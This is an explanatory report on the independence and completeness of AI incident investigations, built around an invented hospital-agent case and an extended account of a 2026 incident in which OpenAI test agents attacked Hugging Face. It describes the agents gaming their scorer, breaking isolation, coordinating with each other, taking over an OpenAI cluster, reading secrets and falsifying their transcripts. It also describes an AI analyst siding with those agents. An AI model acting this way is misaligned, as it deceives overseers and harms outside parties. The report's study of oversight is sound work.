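# Independence and completeness of published investigation reports into AI incidents

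## How an investigation report is made and where it can be changed

An AI incident investigation report explains what happened when an AI system failed, and why, based on an examination of evidence. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, counts events as AI incidents if they lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property or the environment. The public AI Incident Database also counts near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

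The investigated party, meaning the company or public body whose system or conduct is under investigation, usually holds most of the evidence. It has the logs, runs the model and employs the people who were on shift. Outsiders need its cooperation unless they have legal powers to compel it, and cooperation comes with terms. Those terms affect the report's independence and completeness. Independence is the degree to which the investigators, rather than the investigated party, decide the questions, methods, conclusions and publication. Completeness is the degree to which the published report contains what a reader needs to understand and check its conclusions.

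### Kinds of report

Documents called "reports" differ a lot in what they can establish. The shortest is the incident notification, a notice to an authority or an affected party that something has happened. Under the EU's AI Act, a company has two to fifteen days to send one, depending on the harm, which leaves little time to find a cause.

A company's own report describes what happened and usually gives a cause. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote such a report after attackers stole one of its API keys, a credential that lets software use a model. Its staff traced the theft to a researcher's compromised personal instance. Its security consultant, Calif, then validated the findings and made its own assessment, so readers get a second opinion, but from a firm that METR chose.

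In an outside review, people outside the company read its account and judge whether the evidence supports it. METR's publication list includes several such reviews of risk reports by the AI company Anthropic. These cover risks in general rather than a single incident, but the method would be the same. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, describes outside assessment largely as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, but a reviewer who does only that starts from the questions the company thought to ask.

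An audit measures an organisation against a standard or checks whether its statements are accurate, and it can take place without an incident. Calling something an audit does not guarantee that it is thorough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence and can catch negligence or cherry-picked test results, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

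An independent investigation begins with the event and asks open questions about it. Investigating an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, requires a lot of access. According to The Decoder, METR asked in a July 2026 proposal for the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, complete transcripts (the records of an agent's actions and, where kept, its written reasoning), interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents.

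### Before the investigators start

In an invented example, a company called Marlet sells an AI agent that manages hospital appointments. Over one weekend the agent cancels 4,000 of them, and Marlet announces an investigation.

In a commissioned investigation, the investigated party chooses and pays the investigators, hiring a law firm, consultancy or auditor. A public investigator is a state body with legal powers to obtain evidence and publish its findings. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades these arrangements from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, a separate organisation paid by the audited company gets 2, and an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by somebody else gets 3. According to the paper, the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms.

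Paying an auditor the same fee whatever it finds removes only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable result. An investigator that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, took no money from OpenAI for their 2026 investigation of its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but agreed the scope with the company. Marlet invites proposals from three firms and picks the one that describes the cancellations as a problem of hospital staff training.

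The next step is to set the scope, meaning the questions, dates and systems that the investigation may cover. Marlet limits its investigators to the weekend itself, but the software update that gave the agent permission to cancel appointments in bulk went out on the Thursday before. The investigators can work carefully, write nothing false and still miss the cause. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as they go, because important issues may emerge only once the work has begun.

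### Evidence and the tools for reading it

Marlet hands over 300 transcripts that its own engineers selected. It also offers interviews with two managers, with a company lawyer in the room. It does not offer an interview with the engineer who wrote Thursday's update.

How much restricted access hinders an investigator depends on the question being investigated. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying what each could see. One task was to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or had substituted its response to a different input. Across 1,500 small models, seeing the model's internal activity was decisive for that task. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and more computing power mattered more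 than seeing internal activity. Most of the models were far simpler than a commercial agent, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to such agents, but the result on substituted responses is still relevant to any investigation in which the company supplies the evidence.

When investigators get access through the company's own machines, the company may be able to watch what they search for. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders cannot fully trust an evaluation, or its independence, when the evaluators lack privacy.

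A large incident produces more text than a few people can read, so investigators use AI, which the investigated party may supply. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's credits. METR's chief scientist called the resulting AI analysis "very credulous" towards the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In the Marlet case, the investigators ask a model from the same family as the appointment agent to sort the transcripts. The model files the cancellations under "duplicate bookings removed", the reason the agent gave.

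Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow from reliability engineering to put a number on such shared blind spots. Suppose that the audited system and the AI reviewer each miss a given fault with probability p, and that their misses have correlation ρ. Both then miss it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, 4% of faults escape both. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, 12% do. Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones, because n reviewers with correlation ρ are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. At ρ = 0.5, that number never reaches two. Nobody knows the true correlation in a given incident, so the formulas show how correlation weakens review but not by how much in that case. Adding a person who rereads the transcripts on which a conclusion rests, or a model from another developer,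 would lower the correlation.

### From draft to headline

Investigators usually have good reason to show a draft to the investigated party, which knows things they don't. Marlet sends back 140 comments, most of which correct dates and product names. One replaces "Marlet did not test the update" with "testing of the update followed an accelerated process", and the investigators, who have two days left, accept it. Brundage and colleagues would keep the right to comment but have the investigators document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Readers could then see what the company objected to and how the investigators answered.

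Redaction is the removal of specific information from a report before publication. Marlet strikes one paragraph as commercially sensitive. The paragraph gave the number of earlier weekends on which the agent had cancelled appointments, and without it readers will assume this was the first time. A redaction summary statement is meant to prevent such misunderstandings. In it, the investigators themselves state at the start of the report whether anything important to their conclusions was removed. Lucas Sato of METR gave a similar assurance about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, listing what METR had removed (wording from a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, context about an interim report) and adding that none of it affected the conclusions. Readers can rely on such an assurance only to the extent that the investigators were free to say that something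 important had been removed.

Some contracts go further and let the investigated party veto publication of the report. A veto can affect a report even if it is never used, because investigators who want their findings published will write a draft that the company will accept. Control over the publication date is a weaker power, but still useful to the company. Marlet, for example, has ninety days to approve the text and takes eighty-nine, and by then its largest hospital customer has renewed its contract. Outsiders seldom learn of such terms because AI companies and evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts that they negotiate case by case.

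A report can also be changed in its summary, which is all that most people will read. The full eighty-page report on Marlet finds that nobody at the company was watching the agent that weekend. Marlet's press release opens with the statement that outside experts found no sign of intentional wrongdoing, which is true but which nobody had suspected. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, publishes its own report or statement beside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when the company writes the summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair.

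Several parties may handle the findings before they reach the press office, and any of them can change the findings without acting in bad faith. A law firm owes its duty to its client and may deliver its conclusions orally, leaving no document for anyone to request. Consultancies, which want the next contract, and evaluators who depend on a company for access to its next model have a motive to soften harsh conclusions. A regulator may receive the full text but release only a paragraph, because confidentiality rules bind it or because it is still negotiating with the company.

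### Why independence and completeness come apart

An investigator can be independent and still produce an incomplete report. Suppose a university group with no ties to Marlet tests the public version of the agent. It chooses its own questions and publishes whatever it likes, but it has never seen the logs from the weekend and has to guess at the cause. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to that of its staff, may know exactly what happened but have permission to publish only two pages. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for audits in general, between a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal and a larger body of outside auditors who are more independent but see less.

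Evidence that nobody could have tampered with may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a service that recorded the contents of public web addresses and sealed each record cryptographically. It had to exclude 82 addresses because the readings might have been partial, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the instrument would read. The seal on such a record is valid but covers only the first part of the page. They propose stating three things beside every important record: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. An incident report could state the same three things about its transcripts. Marlet's report would then have to include the fact that company engineers picked 300 transcripts out of several thousand.

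### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

Some of the information companies want to withhold deserves protection. They usually cite trade secrets, and the concern is real. As Goyal and colleagues note, outsiders have used even ordinary access to a model to extract its training data or to train a copy of it. Security holes may still be open when the report comes out. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department, warns that publishing every detail of attacks on a model would give the public step-by-step instructions. Transcripts can contain personal data, such as patients' names and illnesses in a hospital case.

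Legal privilege keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. A company that publishes part of its lawyers' findings may have to hand over more of them in court, so its lawyers will often advise it to publish nothing. Naming staff can also be unfair, because an engineer named beside a fatal error may have followed instructions from managers whom the report leaves out. People also speak more openly to investigators who can promise them anonymity.

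Companies and evaluators also fear harsh publicity. Brundage and colleagues observe that a media backlash could lead developers to obscure safety information and assessors to soften their conclusions. As long as access is voluntary, a company that gets bad publicity can also decline to invite anyone next time. This is the hardest reason to weigh, because the fear of publicity applies to any unfavourable sentence, including the main finding, whereas a trade secret or a patient's name appears in a specific passage that an editor can remove. The fear of publicity is a much weaker reason where a public investigator can compel access.

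Publishing a report with its methods and evidence lets readers find mistakes and lets other investigators try to reach the same result. Other developers can also learn from a cause that they might share, which they could not do from a notification or a bare count of incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that when incident reports stay inside the developer, outsiders can neither analyse them nor hold the developer to account.

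ISED proposes to reconcile the two sides by giving some detail to the public, more to trusted bodies such as governments, and detailed findings to the developer. This works well enough for keeping the details of a security hole from the public, but it also means that people harmed by an incident get the least detailed version. A patient who lost an operation date because of Marlet's agent may need the paragraph about earlier weekends to show that the company had been warned.

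## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the intruders were its own agents, and said so publicly on 21 July. Between 13 and 19 July agents had also gained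 full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026).

OpenAI then invited three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, which they had not seen beforehand. They concluded that many agents had received impossible tasks and had started looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. Over 90% of the agents active on the main message board at the time joined in.

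The investigators also documented the terms they worked under, with dates and numbers, in far more detail than outside evaluators usually can. OpenAI had a say at nearly every stage, and readers can see from the investigators' account what difference that made.

### What the agreement covered

On 29 July, OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The first six closely resemble items in a proposal for such investigations that METR had published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question is fair and its answer useful, because by one estimate 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and Greenblatt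 and the two METR researchers found that impossible tasks made agents more likely to cheat. It is also the only question that points to a cause outside OpenAI, which did not build the benchmark.

The agreement left out three questions that METR had proposed: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

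These limits kept the team from completing several lines of inquiry. An OpenAI researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from strangers on a message board. The team could not investigate this, though it would be an important part of any account of the cause. The team also could not assess whether the safety filters that OpenAI had switched off for the test would have prevented the attack, although it thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

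OpenAI also set the period to be examined, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository on the first date and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. In practice, the team could examine little outside the week from 7 July, which some press accounts wrongly give as the agreed period. OpenAI replaced the repository on 6 July, which it said erased the messages that agents had left there, and the team saw only one transcript from before that day. For the rest of the first ten days, the team had OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

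The outside investigation's questions excluded some events that fell within its dates. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, list OpenAI's missed chances to spot the activity. On 27 June one of its teams found evidence of the message board, and on 5 July an outage set off a security investigation. OpenAI still approved a restart of its experiments on 7 July. All of this happened within the agreed period, but the reasons for the restart concern safeguards and staff decisions, which none of the seven questions covered.

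The last restriction was that the team could not use the internal research model that about 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. This was a defensible precaution for a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the events with a solvable task or a smaller budget to see whether the agents behaved differently. The team could describe what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, but could not run experiments to test what caused their behavior.

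The investigation was narrow, and the investigators put the word "brief" in their title. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged in its July proposal that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI has not announced a longer outside inquiry into the questions this one left out.

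### How the evidence grew

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The team made three visits totaling six days, and its understanding changed after each one.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | State of the findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then about 1.2 million | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 1.2 million | Types of message and some of the agents' reasoning understood; sophistication of the coordination unclear |
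| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | About 1.2 million | Joint projects reconstructed; altered transcripts discovered |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search is more likely to find agents while they are breaking in than agents that planned, recruited or assigned work. The full set of message board entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit, so the team warned in its first draft, finished on 1 August, that it could not say how complete the evidence was.

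On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed list of the data that would settle the matter. To save time, they offered to proceed with the data they had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take substantially longer. If the process had ended there, the published report would have been based on the 285.

A simple test during the second visit changed the outcome. The team drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of the fifteen messages about the attack on Hugging Face, the team found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for misses, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained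 roughly 30% of the agent activity. It reported this to the team on 12 August and invited the team back to work with a larger set of transcripts.

The larger set was defined by a simple rule. It included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the address of the main message board. There were 1,196, some of which were among the earlier ones. When the team repeated its test, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent in the set. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, but because of gaps in individual transcripts, it could read only a little over 90% of the activity.

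The findings changed as the evidence did. The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly in the messages, including those in the 285 transcripts, and until the third visit the investigators thought it referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others and organised much of the work on cheating.

The investigators also discovered the altered records late, on their second-to-last day on the premises, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, an agent had falsified the record of its actions. The cases the team found were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, but the transcripts were the investigators' main evidence. A report based on the first two visits would have relied on those records without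 telling readers that some agents had learned to falsify them.

The team needed time as well as more transcripts to find the alterations, because it found them by following up an earlier search for deception that had overlooked them. In a New York Times story republished by The Indian Express, Cotra said that the team understood the complex way the agents organised themselves only on its last day in the building. The findings were still changing on the sixth day and might well have changed again on a seventh or eighth. The investigators mention finding one ambitious experiment by the agents so late that they never learned how it ended.

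More transcripts would not have resolved every doubt. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the team saw no sign that it had, but OpenAI had selected and copied them itself. OpenAI collected the message board data on 20 July, when agents already had administrator access and could perhaps have edited or deleted entries. The team thought material changes were unlikely, but it could not check the days in question because they fell after 13 July.

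### What OpenAI could change in the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The investigators learned nearly everything from OpenAI's records and staff, so OpenAI could have redacted almost all of the report.

The investigators wrote the first draft on OpenAI's premises. On 1 August, OpenAI sent the unfinished text and some supporting material to their outside accounts, and it commented on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. The investigators could study the transcripts only inside OpenAI's offices, so they sometimes could not check details when revising the text elsewhere. The footnotes record several such cases. In one, other agents pressed an agent to sacrifice its own task for the group. The investigators had an excerpt in which the agent decided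 to make the sacrifice, but they could not confirm that it did.

Some of OpenAI's comments corrected mistakes, while others led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators disclose this but do not show which passages they changed, so readers cannot tell a corrected date from a softened judgement. Documenting the company's responses, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, would have let readers distinguish corrections from other changes.

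The investigators may have given way on some points because METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the team knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. In a footnote, Greenblatt and the METR researchers write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

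Few investigators admit in print that they had reasons to be diplomatic, and the admission helps readers decide which parts of the report to trust. Diplomacy could more easily affect the adjectives, the order of topics and the praise for OpenAI's cooperation than the count of agents that joined the attack. Outsiders cannot measure the effect because the earlier drafts are private. OpenAI would not have needed to ask for diplomatic treatment, since the team had its own reasons to keep the company willing to cooperate.

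OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning the public could read. The team's private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim excerpts. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The team paraphrased some others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets and its uncertain guesses with a second kind of bracket. The agents wrote in terse jargon of their own, so paraphrasing them often involved interpretation. In one passage, an agent considered whether a falsified record would get past the scorer. The team was so unsure of the passage's meaning that it published neither the original words nor a paraphrase.

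A company may have good reason to protect its models' raw reasoning, but allowing a fixed number of excerpts is an odd way to do it, because it ignores what each excerpt would reveal. Thirty excerpts are still far more than OpenAI published itself. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* points out that the company's own report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning.

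In a redaction summary statement at the front of the report, the team states that OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where the report explicitly notes otherwise. OpenAI may therefore have removed important information in places that the text marks, and a reader has to go through 91 pages to find them. Most of the marked redactions concern numbers, such as the length of transcripts, the size of the agents' budgets and how often their working environments reset. The team adds that the missing details about the resets were not material for understanding the incident.

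It gives no such assurance about another marked redaction, which removed some context on how the main research model had been trained and used. The scope already excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The redaction and the scope therefore leave out parts of the same explanation, but the statement at the front covers only the redaction.

Wherever it appears, the statement covers only information that the investigators had and OpenAI removed. It does not cover excluded questions, a transcript from 15 July that the team never received, or changes of emphasis and tone that the team made itself. The web version by Greenblatt and the METR researchers prints the dates in scope directly above the statement, which gives readers some warning, but it mentions the excluded subjects only in the body.

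The statement gave the investigators some power, within its limits, because they could have told readers that OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it. OpenAI knew this when it chose its redactions. In a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

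### OpenAI's model as the analyst

Semafor estimated that the transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. The three investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credits from the company. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. It also gave them a version without the filters that had at first interfered with work on hacking material. The team says it could not have investigated so much data in the time available without AI. But Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it.

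For each search, the team instructed Sol to go through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. Sol listed the most relevant entries in each stretch of text, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random samples, went back to the transcripts where necessary, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked selected passages by hand. They ran twelve searches over the full set, which produced well over a thousand pages of AI-written analysis. For three of the searches, including the one on how the agents organised their teams, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final output.

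Some of the errors were ordinary. An AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The bias was more troubling, because Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a description that made it look harmless. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The team then had a second AI agent review the case. It replied that the first write-up may have been too harsh, since the agent in the transcript had obtained approval from the message board, which consisted of other agents taking part in the attack.

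The investigators warn that Sol's summaries may therefore be too charitable about the agents' motives and deceptions, and may also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. These biases are most likely to affect the finding that agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans, because it depends heavily on Sol's searches. An analyst that adopts the agents' perspective is likely to miss deceit, and Sol's search for deception overlooked the altered transcripts.

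The finding that no agent tried to alert a human is more reliable. Sol found between three and six agents that briefly considered it and none that acted. An analyst biased in the agents' favor would be more likely to overstate the number of would-be whistleblowers than to understate it, so the true number is unlikely to be much higher.

The report supports some of its claims about the agents' motive better than others. The team showed that agents on the board already had a way to produce the answers to their test within hours of finding one another. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how it worked. Before the report, most people believed that the agents had attacked to steal the answers, and Platformer acknowledged having made that mistake itself. The team had AI agents label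 the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. By the same labels, the main motive was understanding the scorer for around 60% and getting solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The investigators say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not inspect the labels carefully. The messages themselves are good evidence that the agents had the answers, but the proportions rest on Sol's judgement.

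Sol might also have lied. It had cooperated with other agents in the attack, and reading their transcripts might have made it more inclined to do so again. The investigators noticed no specific lie, but were not confident that they would have caught one. Having a model from another developer read even a sample of the same transcripts would have provided a check. Greenblatt and the METR researchers name only OpenAI models among their tools and do not say whether they could have used others. OpenAI was unlikely to want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running a freely available model on its own machines would have avoided that problem, but might have been too slow for the team.

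### Criticism and replies

The outside report disclosed alarming facts about OpenAI's agents, though the editing terms may have affected its tone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews it closely in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, and by default trusts it to be accurate. He found it astonishing, after being disappointed by OpenAI's own report, which mostly confirmed what was already known.

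The most serious criticism is about what the team did not get to examine, and it came partly from inside one of the two organisations. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, said in the New York Times story carried by The Indian Express that the investigation had covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Most of that takeover happened after 13 July. Platformer notes that OpenAI says little about it, and quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence does not rule out that agents set up lasting hidden operations inside the company. Patel doubted that they had. An investigation covering the week after 13 July could have provided evidence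 on the question.

OpenAI's reason for choosing 13 July makes sense if the subject is the attack on Hugging Face, which ended then. The choice of subject is harder to defend, because it directed the outside investigators to harm that Hugging Face could see much of for itself, and away from the harm inside OpenAI, which only OpenAI could see. OpenAI may have had a practical reason, since it was still investigating at the time, but that would be a reason for the investigators to visit later.

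Other critics objected to the arrangement as a whole. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers, but point out that there were three of them, that they had six days, and that the company that built the model chose both the investigators and what they saw. Some online commenters went further and said that nobody should call the report independent. They argued that OpenAI did not need to censor anything, because it could decline to invite METR or Redwood next time, or stop supplying credits. They did not blame the investigators. The footnote about working relationships supports at least part of their argument.

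The investigation was partly independent by the definition used here. The investigators chose their own methods and reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI had more say over the questions, controlled access to the evidence, and could remove non-public information from the text. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* nevertheless calls the work a "third-party assessment" and the resulting document an "independent report". Readers cannot tell from either label how OpenAI and the investigators divided these decisions.

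Heidy Khlaaf, who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, challenged the secrecy. Khlaaf told The New York Times that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access to those systems. The comparison weakens the case for keeping evidence from investigators. It is less relevant to what they may publish afterwards, because an inspector can see a confidential design without publishing it.

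Some of these criticisms have good answers. OpenAI had no legal duty to admit anyone or publish so much detail, as Platformer stresses. It let the team read over a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which it attested were unredacted, and nine of its researchers answered questions at some length during a crisis. It also invited the team back twice. The second invitation is the best evidence of good faith, because OpenAI had already settled for a less complete report. It then ran a larger version of the team's test, confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing, and supplied the missing transcripts instead of stopping at 285, which led to a more alarming report.

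These replies address the suspicion that OpenAI hid evidence about the seven questions, but not Shlegeris's complaint about the choice of questions. They also show how much depended on OpenAI's decisions. The team asked for the remaining transcripts on 3 August and got them twelve days later because OpenAI had changed its mind. Cotra, quoted by Jackson and Ford, said that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. Jackson and Ford agree, but they concede that government control has its own pitfalls and that nobody has settled what a standing system of outside investigation should look like or how to give it enforcement power.

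## Other accounts of the Hugging Face incident and what they added

Hugging Face and OpenAI also published their own accounts of the July attack, some of them weeks before the outside report. Hugging Face knew what the agents had done on its servers, and OpenAI had nearly all the other information, including records of what its staff had noticed and when. Comparing the accounts shows what each company left out and how long readers had to wait for it.

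### From the first notice to the technical report

Hugging Face published the first account on 16 July, without knowing whose agents had broken in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 events, could not tell which model was behind them, and was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data. It analysed the log with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, after the commercial models it had tried earlier refused to process real attack commands. As a result, Hugging Face did not rely on a model from the company under investigation, whereas the outside team at OpenAI later did.

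In its first post, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. Reuters reported that the intrusion had lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI had taken several more days to connect it to its agents. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Five weeks after its first post, OpenAI confirmed both the dates and the delay in its technical report.

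Hugging Face's technical timeline, published on 27 July, quotes commands verbatim and gives times to the minute (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but those actions could not show what the agents were thinking. "As far as we were able to infer", Hugging Face wrote, the agents were trying to cheat and expected to find ExploitGym's solutions on its site (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents were cheating, but the outside team found that most of them already had the answers, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms.

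On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first post. It disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack: one as a relay, one to store data and two only for reading. It also mentioned, in brackets, "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations".

OpenAI staff first described the agents' message board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and traced the activity back to May. They also explained how the company learned it was responsible. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same attack. The 38-page technical report followed on 26 August, along with a shorter summary post.

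### What each account left out

| Fact | First set out by | Left out by |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood, 26 August | OpenAI's technical report, which gives no total |
| OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May | OpenAI, 26 August | OpenAI's July posts |
| Agents took over an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July | OpenAI, in outline at Black Hat and in detail on 26 August | OpenAI's July posts; METR and Redwood, whose agreed period ended on 13 July |
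| Agents used four accounts on four other services | OpenAI, 28 July | OpenAI's technical report, which gives no total |
| Training had rewarded similar behaviour | OpenAI, 26 August | OpenAI's July posts; METR and Redwood, whose scope excluded training |

OpenAI itself supplied every fact in the table except the number of agents, and it had no obvious need to publish some of them. But it was slow to publish the facts that reflected worst on its staff, and a hurried reader could still miss them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. After the alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the ExploitGym run. OpenAI describes both episodes in the body of the technical report, but neither appears in the dated table of key events at the back, which goes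 from 26 June straight to 29 June. That table includes staff responses on 5 and 19 July, so its heading, which refers to technical events, does not seem to explain the omissions.

In describing the takeover of its own cluster, OpenAI writes in the body that agents gained access to authentication tokens for its secrets management service, where it stores passwords and keys. Only the table gives the number of secrets read, 956.

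OpenAI's account of training was the most valuable addition, because nobody else could have supplied it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test setup, reached the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that agents had learned to pass each other notes through improvised channels. It also found that the more serious cases rose sharply during training. These findings come from OpenAI's searches of its own records, and its graph of the probing covers only "some part of training" for one run.

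Forlini listed other gaps for Fortune. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, and did not respond when Forlini asked about it. Its report contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's slightly shorter one includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also left out the messages its staff had shown at Black Hat, although the summary post partly makes up for that with more than a dozen short excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning. The missing prompt is more serious, because without it readers cannot judge how far its wording encouraged the agents to try anything that might work.

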